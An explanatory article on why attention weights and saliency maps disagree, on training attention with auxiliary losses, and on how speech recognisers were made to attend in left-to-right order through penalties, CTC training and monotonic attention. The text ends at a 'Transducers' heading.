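# Training attention to match saliency maps or to move in order: auxiliary losses and their precedent in speech recognition

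## What are attention weights and saliency maps, and why do they disagree?

Attention is an operation in which a neural network takes a weighted average of information from several positions of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the short frames of a sound recording. Each position's share of the average is its attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. Because the network already computes a weight for each position when producing its answer, researchers have long drawn the weights as a heat map over the input and read the map as a record of what the network used.

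An attribution method takes a trained network, an input and an output, and estimates how much each input element affected the output. The resulting scores form a saliency map. For the same network and sentence, the attention weights and the saliency map are often highest on different words.

One proposed remedy, attention regularisation, adds a term to the training objective that pushes the attention weights towards a chosen pattern, which can be a saliency map, the words that people marked as important, or a fixed order such as left to right. Speech recognition has had methods for left-to-right attention since 2014, because speech and its transcript run in the same order. Regularisation may produce a better-looking heat map without making the network rely on the highlighted words, so each result needs its own evidence.

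### How attention works

Most language models today are transformers, an architecture from 2017. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out what follows. The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every position. To update one position, it takes the query there and computes the dot product with the key at each position j, divided by the square root of the key's length d:

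sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

These are the scores. Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores, and training would slow down. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

With two positions and scores of 2.2 and 0, for instance, the weights come out at 0.9 and 0.1. Finally the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

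output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

One such computation is called an attention head. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. It adds this product to the vector that entered the layer (a residual connection) and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, one position at a time. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with six layers in the encoder, which processes the input, and six in the decoder, which produces the output.

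In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder, so each weight links an output position to an input position, such as a letter in a transcript to a frame of audio.

The encoder just described has 48 heads, and each head has 400 weights for a sentence of 20 tokens. Anyone who wants one number per token must pick a head or average over many, and different choices give different maps. Vaswani and colleagues still mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention, because many heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence.

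The early dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions mostly concerned a simpler network, a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer. The LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a state vector at each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make a prediction. Each word has exactly one weight, so there is no choice about which weights to examine. But each word's vector also carries information from the surrounding words, which is a large part of why attention weights and saliency maps disagree.

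### Three attribution methods

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Input times gradient multiplies this rate by the input itself. For a token with vector xᵢ and a class score f, the saliency is

∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ

where ∇f(xᵢ) stands for the gradient of f with respect to that token's vector. In a linear model, whose output is a sum of coefficients times inputs, this product is exactly the term that the input adds to the sum. In a deep network it is only a local approximation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a tiny case where it fails. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so input times gradient gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

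Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids the flat spot. It starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so x gets the full credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

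Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms, but that doesn't quite mean it gives the true contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Other reasonable rules give different answers. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley-Shubik method, a rule from the economics of cost-sharing, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". A saliency map is therefore an estimate that depends on assumptions, and disagreement with it doesn't prove that attention is wrong.

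*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces attention through many layers back to the input tokens without using gradients. For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights over heads into a matrix W. It then averages W with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection, to get A = 0.5W + 0.5I, and multiplies the A matrices of all the layers together. Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer network the first token gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the second, and the second token attends only to itself. The first row of A is then (0.6, 0.4) in each layer. After two layers the first token's row is (0.36, 0.64), because information from the second token arrives by two paths. The upper layer takes 0.4 directly from the second token's position, and another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 comes through the first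 token's position, where the lower layer had already mixed it in.

Rollout uses only the attention weights and ignores the size of the values and the effect of the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact change in the network's internal vectors. Rollout also isn't tied to any particular output. *AtMan* (2023) introduced a rival method and compared it with a version of rollout adapted to models that generate text. At locating the relevant passage in a question-answering data set, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the rival. Abnar and Zuidema had foreseen some of this weakness. A decoder that processes text only from left to right gives early tokens extra attention simply because more positions can attend to them. Their paper advised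 correcting for this before using rollout on such a model.

### What counts as a good explanation

We can judge a heat map by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people consider the reason for the answer, or by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the map with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has the right answer to compare the map with.

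DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English data sets with human rationales, adopted two measures that have become standard. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class on input x, and r the tokens that the explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a model is 95% confident in its prediction and its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If its confidence is 90% with only those tokens, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, a confusing but settled convention. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues highlighted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results.

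They then evaluated attention, plain gradients, random scores and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The two data sets below are film reviews and e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "Agreement" measures how closely each method's scores match human rationales (area under the precision-recall curve, higher is better).

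| DeYoung and colleagues | Reviews: compr. | Reviews: suff. | Reviews: agreement | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. | e-SNLI: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.357 |

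Gradients and LIME both beat attention in comprehensiveness on all seven data sets, but attention agreed best with the human rationales on five. These results fit the suspicion that attention is more plausible than faithful. The sufficiency results fit it less well, because attention did better than gradients on five of the seven data sets.

Results for a transformer are similar but noisier. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) tested ELECTRA, a transformer language model, on sentence pairs. Comprehensiveness was 0.097 for last-layer attention, 0.101 for input times gradient and 0.175 for integrated gradients. The standard errors over five runs were between 0.08 and 0.11, so even the largest gap could be due to chance.

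*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out a weakness of both measures. The model's confidence may drop simply because a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a stricter definition. The scores must predict the effect of interventions on the input to within a stated tolerance, and training must have included the kind of altered input those interventions produce. Most of the experiments on attention would fail the second condition.

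### Where the disagreement comes from

Consider an attention head with two tokens. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the values are single numbers, 0.1 and 5. The output is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59

The second token contributes 0.5 of the 0.59 output, about 85%, but receives only a tenth of the attention, so a heat map of the weights would highlight the wrong token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this effect in BERT, a widely used transformer encoder, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They measured the length of the whole term that each token adds to the sum, which is its weight times its transformed value. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the values at these tokens are short, so the tokens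 contribute little. For the separator, higher weights tended to go with shorter values, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and the lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their average. The two-token example is therefore an extreme case, and the weights are less misleading among ordinary words, at least within one head.

In the same example, with the weights held fixed, the gradients of the output with respect to the two values are 0.9 and 0.1, which are the attention weights themselves. Multiplying each gradient by its value gives the contributions 0.09 and 0.5 again. Bastings and Filippova draw this distinction more generally. A gradient alone measures sensitivity, the effect that a small change would have, while input times gradient and integrated gradients estimate what the actual input contributed. Some of the reported disagreement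 between "attention" and "saliency" therefore depends on which quantity a researcher computed. A real network is more complicated because changing a token also changes the scores, and therefore the weights.

Depth also makes attention weights and saliency maps disagree. After the first layer, the vector at a word's position is a mixture of many words, so a high weight on that position in layer six is a weight on the mixture. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the words one by one and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between raw attention and this measure was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. With rollout, it rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last, so undoing the mixture helped a great deal. Rollout helped little on a pre-trained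 model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was close to zero for both raw attention (0.09) and rollout (0.13).

### The debate over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*, which tested two expectations. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. The tests covered text classification, question answering and natural language inference, mainly with bidirectional LSTMs.

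Jain and Wallace measured the correlations with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Leaving words out one at a time instead of using gradients gave similar figures. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the film-review figure rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the LSTM's mixing of words causes much of the mismatch. They acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth and that many irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was much higher than the correlation of either with attention.

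To test the other expectation, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while shifting the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The search often came close to the largest difference mathematically possible. However, changing the weights did change the prediction when the model inferred from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, presumably because a few telltale words contained the evidence.

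Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their data were questions sorted by topic and three collections of reviews. In models that attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because a review may make its point in several sentences, which is not a fault of the weights.

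In a more informative test, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Attention still usually beat a random order. In models without an encoder, where each vector represents only one word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, and the pattern across encoders matches what Jain and Wallace found.

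Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but challenged the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights picked for a single text do not belong to any model that training could produce. An average film review has 179 words, and the weights only need to preserve one output number, so it is unsurprising that another combination works. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

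Several tests supported this. When equal weights replaced the learned attention, the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They argued that a data set where equal weights do as well can't test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the model doesn't need attention there. Retraining with eight random seeds showed that attention varied a lot by chance on some data sets. They then froze the LSTM's attention weights and used them to guide a simpler network that treats each word in isolation. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights, so the LSTM's weights do carry information about which words matter.

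Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test bears most on attention regularisation. They trained a second model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as far from the original's as possible. On film reviews, one such model had clearly different attention (a divergence of 0.405, where the maximum is 0.693) and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. In the guided network, more extreme adversarial weights did badly on three of the four data sets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter took as a sign that ordinary attention had learned something the adversary lacked. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that nobody should expect "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

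This exchange refuted the claim that attention is arbitrary but did not overturn the correlations. Bastings and Filippova concluded that developers who want to know which words mattered for a prediction have no reason to use attention, because saliency methods address that question directly and need only one extra backward pass. They also noted that attention is often dispensable in text classification, whereas a translation system gets much worse with equal attention weights. Findings from classifiers may therefore not carry over to cross-attention, in translation or in speech recognition.

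### Evidence from newer language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) examined the dispute in models that generate text, using GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models. Function tokens, meaning punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", seemed to help these models retain context, since adding commas at clause boundaries improved later predictions. If the benefit came through attention, more attention to function tokens should help further. Dangal and Shakya therefore added a constant to the score of every function token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve on GPT-2 or the smaller Llama and seemed to get worse on the larger one, while gains and losses on OPT roughly cancelled out. Dangal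 and Shakya interpret this to mean that function tokens matter through what the model has computed at those positions, and that average attention describes the model's behaviour but doesn't cause it.

As an intervention, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment is small. The Llama results rest on two random seeds each. The paper confirms the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, not at the longer distances where it reports no benefit. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The intervention is also crude because it applies a uniform push to all heads at once in a finished model. A model trained with such a push might have learned to use it.

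### Training attention to explain better

The debate led to that proposal. Jain and Wallace called for new kinds of attention that would both predict well and give insight into predictions, and they mentioned tying attention to human rationales as one way. Bastings and Filippova describe two early attempts from 2020 that worked indirectly. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTM states to differ more from one another, and Tutek and Šnajder trained each state to stay closer to its own word. Both methods aim to reduce the mixing of words that had caused much of the mismatch. Xie and colleagues propose training the attention weights directly.

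The tool for this is an auxiliary loss. Training adjusts a network to reduce a task loss, a number that measures its errors. An auxiliary loss is a second number, added to give the network some further property:

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

When the factor λ (lambda) is zero, the network trains as usual, and as λ grows, training gives up more accuracy for the extra property. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses this form for text classifiers, with an auxiliary loss that measures the distance between a heat map and a human rationale. The target can also be a computed saliency map instead of a human rationale, or a monotonic alignment, in which later outputs never go back to earlier inputs.

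The two-token head shows that whether such a loss makes attention accurate depends on the target. If the target is the true contributions, 0.15 and 0.85, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are each off by 0.75, and training will push them towards it. The output can stay the same if the values change to about 0.6 and 0.59, since 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.59 ≈ 0.59. The weights would then accurately reflect the contributions. If the target instead comes from a person who marked the first token as the reason, the original weights are off by only 0.1 each, so the loss is already low even though 85% of the head's output still comes from the second token.

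## How did speech recognisers learn to attend from left to right?

Speech and its transcript have a monotonic alignment, meaning that they run in the same order. *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments* (Raffel, Luong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a recording of "good morning", in which the sound of "good" always comes before the sound of "morning". Traditional recognisers used hidden Markov models, statistical models that pass through a series of states in step with the sound, so they could not process a recording out of order.

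Attention removed that limit. It came from machine translation, where the decoder has to be free to move back and forth through the source sentence because word order differs between languages. An attention-based recogniser writes the transcript one symbol at a time. A symbol may be a letter, a piece of a word or a phoneme, which is a unit of sound such as "k". For each symbol, cross-attention scores the encoder's vector for every frame against the decoder's current state. In the basic version, the score doesn't explicitly include where the attention was for the previous symbol.

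### What goes wrong without a constraint

Sounds recur in speech, and similar sounds produce similar vectors. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014) plotted the attention weights of a recogniser that could select any frame. A repeated "k", together with the short closure before it, disrupted the weights, and a repeated "w" did so to a lesser degree. The decoder may transcribe a passage again if the weight falls on the earlier occurrence of a sound, or skip the words in between if it falls on the later one.

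In *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning*, Kim, Hori and Watanabe (2016) found that noise makes this worse and that attention is hard to train from scratch on long inputs, which have many frames and no guidance about which ones are relevant. Earlier systems dealt with this by restricting attention to a narrow window, but researchers had to set the window's parameters by hand to suit the training data.

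On very long recordings, recognisers with ordinary attention fail in a different way, by leaving out much of the speech. Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of End-to-End Models for Long-Form Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers on clips of at most 17 seconds and tested them on YouTube videos of 2 to 9 minutes, split only at silences. Ordinary attention had a word error rate of 67.1%, which is the number of words omitted, added or wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Omissions accounted for 63.2 of the 67.1 points and additions for only 0.7, so looping was rare.

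### The 2014 penalty on moving backwards

Chorowski and colleagues added a term to the training loss for every phoneme whose attention moves backwards. Suppose that the recording has n frames, that b₁ to bₙ are the attention weights for the previous phoneme, and that a₁ to aₙ are the weights for the current one. Write Aᵢ for the cumulative sum a₁ + … + aᵢ, and Bᵢ for b₁ + … + bᵢ. The penalty is

p = max(0, Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ))

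where i runs over all n frames. When the current attention lies earlier in the recording than the previous attention, its cumulative sum rises sooner and the penalty is positive.

The formula has a simpler form. The weight aₖ appears in Aₖ and in every later sum up to Aₙ, which makes n + 1 − k times. Adding up all the cumulative sums therefore gives

Σᵢ Aᵢ = Σₖ (n + 1 − k) aₖ = n + 1 − μ(a)

where μ(a) = Σₖ k aₖ is the mean attended position. The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. The same holds for B, so n + 1 cancels in the subtraction and leaves

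p = max(0, μ(b) − μ(a))

The penalty is the number of frames the mean attended position has moved back, or zero if it has not moved back.

In an example with five frames, the weights for the previous phoneme are (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0), with a mean position of 3.0. The weights for the current phoneme are (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0), with a mean position of 2.2, so the penalty is 0.8. The original formula gives the same penalty, since the cumulative sums add up to 3.0 for the previous phoneme and 3.8 for the current one.

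Training reduces the penalty by changing the attention scores before the softmax. A small increase in the score of frame k shifts the mean position at a rate of aₖ(k − μ(a)). In the example, this rate is −0.12 for each of the first two frames and 0.24 for the third, so training lowers the first two scores and raises the third. The penalty does not change the scores of frames 4 and 5 because their attention weights are zero. It also falls if the previous phoneme's attention moves earlier, so it does not identify which phoneme's attention was in the wrong place.

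The penalty depends only on mean positions, so it can miss attention that moves backwards. If the current weights were (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), their mean position would be 3.0 and the penalty would be zero, although half of the attention has gone back to the first frame. The penalty is also zero when the mean jumps ahead or stays where it is. It therefore discourages loops but not skips, which matter more in long recordings.

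Chorowski and colleagues also multiplied the exponential of each frame's score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the frame's distance to the previous mean position. After training, the gate was largest for frames about four steps ahead, let through frames roughly 0 to 12 steps ahead, and suppressed any behind. In the split example, such a gate would remove most of the weight on the first frame. It would also limit long jumps. The penalty acts only in training, but the gate also operates when the recogniser transcribes new speech.

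They tested the recogniser on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences with phoneme transcripts. Its phoneme error rate was 18.57%, against 18.79% for the best hidden Markov hybrid in their comparison and 17.7% for the best published recurrent network. The recogniser also needed little search. When it took only the most likely phoneme at each step, its error rate was 18.61%, while the hybrid's rose to 33.0% under the same restriction.

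None of these figures isolates the effect of the penalty. Chorowski and colleagues trained only one network because training was so slow, and they switched on the gate and the penalty together after it had begun to produce good phoneme sequences. They set the penalty's coefficient to 1 after preliminary experiments and did not tune it. The evidence for an effect on attention is two plots, one from a model with both the gate and the penalty and one from a model free to select any frame. Attention is narrow and moves steadily forward in the first plot, but the gate alone could have caused this.

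### Joint training with CTC

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from 2006, uses neither attention nor a decoder. At every frame, a network assigns a probability to each possible label, including a special blank. A fixed rule then turns a sequence of frame labels into a transcript by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. With three frames, five labellings produce the transcript "no" (– marks a blank): n n o, n o o, n o –, n – o, and – n o.

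CTC multiplies the probabilities along each labelling and adds up the products. Suppose the probabilities of "n", "o" and the blank are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the third. The products for the five labellings that spell "no" are 0.126, 0.126, 0.036, 0.168 and 0.063, which sum to 0.519. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, about 0.66. In all five labellings, "n" comes before "o", so evidence for the letters in the wrong order does not lower the loss. The forward-backward algorithm computes the sum without listing the labellings, which are far too numerous in a real recording.

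CTC has a weakness of its own. It treats the labels of different frames as independent given the sound, so it learns little about spelling, whereas an attention decoder takes account of every letter it has already written. Kim, Hori and Watanabe trained one encoder for both purposes, with a CTC output on top of it and an attention decoder beside that:

loss = λ × CTC loss + (1 − λ) × attention loss

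Here "attention loss" means the ordinary error in the attention decoder's transcript, so both terms measure mistakes on the same task. The experiments used two sets of recordings of newspaper text read aloud, and CHiME-4, a set of noisy recordings made on a tablet in cafés, streets and public transport. The table gives the percentage of characters wrong on the test sets.

| Kim, Hori and Watanabe | Newspaper, 80 hours | Newspaper, 15 hours | Noisy, 18 hours |
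|---|---|---|---|
| CTC alone | 8.97 | 20.34 | 48.79 |
| Attention, content only | 11.08 | 20.06 | 54.25 |
| Attention, content and location | 8.17 | 17.01 | 47.58 |
| Joint, λ = 0.2 | 7.36 | 14.53 | 44.99 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 8.31 | 16.24 | 46.49 |
| Joint, λ = 0.8 | 8.45 | 21.30 | 48.34 |

"Location" means that a frame's score also depends on the previous symbol's attention weights around that frame. On all three sets, this change lowered the error rate by more than adding the CTC loss did afterwards. Much of the benefit of order thus came from giving the attention mechanism its previous weights. The CTC loss lowered the error rate further at λ = 0.2, but most of that gain disappeared with more weight on CTC, and at λ = 0.8 the joint model did worse than attention alone on both newspaper sets.

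The joint model also learned to align sooner. On one noisy sentence that Kim, Hori and Watanabe chose by hand, its attention formed a clean diagonal by the fifth pass through the training data, while attention without CTC had not done so by the ninth. They concluded that CTC had guided the alignment to be monotonic, but the error rates may have improved for another reason. The joint model also did better on clean speech, where misalignment should matter less, and they suggested that CTC might simply help the encoder generalise, which they left for future experiments to test.

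Unlike the 2014 penalty and every other form of attention regularisation, the CTC loss does not refer to the attention weights. It trains the encoder to produce vectors from which the symbols can be read off in order, so any effect on attention is indirect. It also stayed in use longer than the 2014 penalty. *Adaptive Sparse and Monotonic Attention for Transformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes joint training as the standard recipe for most attention-based recognisers.

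The CTC output can also be useful after training. In *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention Based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Hori, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) combined its scores with those of the attention decoder and a language model while searching for the best transcript. A candidate transcript that doesn't match the audio in order, for example because it repeats or omits a passage, then gets a low CTC score. The attention score can still outweigh the CTC score, so some misalignments may remain.

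### Hard monotonic attention

Ordinary attention needs the whole recording before it can compute the weights for the first symbol, which makes live captioning impossible. The amount of computation also grows with the number of frames multiplied by the number of symbols. No penalty removes these problems, so Raffel and colleagues built left-to-right order into the mechanism to solve both.

For each symbol, the recogniser starts at the frame where it stopped for the previous symbol and scans to the right. At each frame j it computes a stopping probability pⱼ. When pⱼ exceeds 0.5, the scan stops and the decoder receives only that frame's vector. The attention cannot move back, and it does not depend on later frames.

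A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so training uses the expected outcome. Suppose the scan for the previous symbol stopped at frame 2 of a four-frame recording, and the stopping probabilities at frames 2, 3 and 4 are now 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The scan stops at frame 2 with probability 0.1, at frame 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and at frame 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243. Training uses these three probabilities as attention weights. The remaining 0.027 is the probability that the scan reaches the end without stopping, in which case the decoder receives a vector of zeros. In use, the recogniser would stop at frame 3. To make training more like use, Raffel and colleagues added random noise before computing the probabilities in training, which encourages the network to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1.

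On recordings of people reading newspaper text, hard monotonic attention had a word error rate of 17.4%, against 16.0% for an otherwise identical network with ordinary attention. The rate was 16.5% when the recogniser also used the softer attention weights from training. This suggests most of the added error came from relying on a single frame rather than from the fixed order. *Alignment Knowledge Distillation for Online Streaming Attention-based Speech Recognition* (2021) likewise attributes poor accuracy to the restriction to a single encoder output.

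Raffel and colleagues also tried the mechanism on English-to-Vietnamese translation, which requires reordering some words. The quality score fell only from 23.3 to 23.0. To translate "a huge famine", whose words change order in Vietnamese, the network attended to "famine", by which point the encoder had read the whole phrase. The ordered attention worked because each vector already contained information from earlier words. The same mixing made attention weights misleading in text classifiers.

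### Chunkwise attention and its auxiliary losses

*Monotonic Chunkwise Attention* (Chiu and Raffel, 2017) relaxed the single-frame rule. The scan still stops at one frame, but the decoder then applies ordinary soft attention to a short window of frames ending there. With a window of one frame, this is the same as hard monotonic attention. Longer windows allow some reordering within the window, and the recogniser can still transcribe live.

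On the same newspaper data, the best of eight training runs with chunkwise attention reached a word error rate of 13.9%, against 14.2% for the best run with ordinary attention. Chiu and Raffel reported that the two methods perform equally well, though chunkwise attention was slightly worse on average, at 15.0% against 14.6%.

The method turned out to be difficult to train. In the four-frame example, 0.027 of the weight went missing. Each symbol's weights build on those of the previous symbol, so such losses compound. If every symbol kept 90% of the total before it, only about 12% would be left after 20 symbols. Inaguma, Mimura and Kawahara (2020), in *CTC-synchronous Training for Monotonic Attention Model*, used a remedy from earlier work, the quantity loss:

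quantity loss = |U − Σ (all attention weights)|

where U is the number of symbols in the transcript. Each symbol should use a total weight of 1, so the weights for the whole transcript should add up to U. On 210 hours of recorded lectures, this lowered the word error rate of chunkwise attention from 12.6% to 9.8%, close to the 9.5% of ordinary attention. On a larger set of 960 hours of audiobooks the gain was smaller, from 3.6% to 3.3% on the easier test set, and an earlier study with 3,400 hours had found no benefit. The quantity loss seems to matter most when training data is scarce.

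A correct total does not put the weights in the right place. A mistake early in the scan can push all later stopping points too far to the right, because the scan never returns. Inaguma and colleagues therefore took reference positions from a CTC output on the same encoder. A trained CTC network tends to give each symbol a sharp peak at one frame, and the loss compares that frame, cᵢ for symbol i, with the attention:

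synchronisation loss = (1/U) Σᵢ |cᵢ − Σⱼ j αᵢⱼ|

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that symbol i gives to frame j. The inner sum is the mean attended position from the 2014 penalty, but this time the loss compares it with a target. It therefore discourages leaps forward as well as steps back, though attention split evenly around the target still escapes. It also encourages a proper total. If the weights for a symbol sum to only 0.5 and all sit on the correct frame 40, the inner sum is 20 and the loss for that symbol is 20.

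For a recogniser that uses less than a second of upcoming audio, the synchronisation loss lowered the error rate on lectures from 11.3% to 9.9%, with the largest gains on long utterances. On audiobooks, the error rate fell from 4.1% to 3.9% on the easier test set and stayed at 11.2% on the harder one. Plots also showed a shorter delay between the CTC peaks and the stopping points, which matters for live use.

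Transformers pose a further problem because they have several cross-attention heads, each of which needs its own scan. Zhao and colleagues gave every head a monotonic process and added a regularisation term to prune redundant heads. The character error rate on Mandarin speech fell from 9.33% to 9.00%, and the word error rate on English newspaper text from 9.58% to 9.36%. Sharpening the softmax in the self-attention layers, with no constraint on order, lowered the error rates more, to 8.64% and 8.80%. Using both made little further difference, giving 8.59% and 8.64%.

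### Treating the position as unknown

Hard and chunkwise attention commit to a position for each symbol and cannot revise it. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *A study of latent monotonic attention variants*, objected that a recogniser often can't locate the next word until it has processed a little more audio. They treated the position as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model must infer along with the transcript. The attention weights serve as probabilities for the next position, with the probability of every earlier position set to zero. The search for the best transcript then keeps several combinations of words and positions, and can drop one that later scores poorly.

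On recorded telephone conversations, hard attention with this search had a word error rate of 14.4%, the same as ordinary attention, and 14.8% when it had to choose the most likely position immediately. A version that attends to a small window around the position also reached 14.4%. These results depended on starting the ordered models from the parameters of a network trained with unrestricted attention. With much less of this pretraining and a shorter training run, hard attention had an error rate of 15.8%, compared with 15.3% for ordinary attention. The 2014 penalty and the synchronisation loss were also added only after a first stage of training. A network seems to learn to attend in order more easily once it has learned roughly where the sounds are.

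Zeyer, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonic Segmental Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition*, divided the recording into consecutive segments, one per symbol, and applied soft attention within each. This guarantees that the segments are in order and cover every frame. At first the recogniser had a word error rate of 25.3%, compared with 15.9% for ordinary attention, and omissions accounted for 17.2 points of the 25.3. In one sentence it dropped the words "you know" and still scored the result higher than the correct transcript. This can happen because a segment can span several words while the attention inside it selects the frames of only one, and the score does not reflect that the others are missing.

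The remedy was a small network that predicts where each segment ends. With this network and no separate symbols for silence, the error rate fell to 14.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary attention. So a recogniser can attend in strict order across the entire recording and still leave words out. A constraint on order also needs some estimate of how much speech each symbol should take up.

### Transducers

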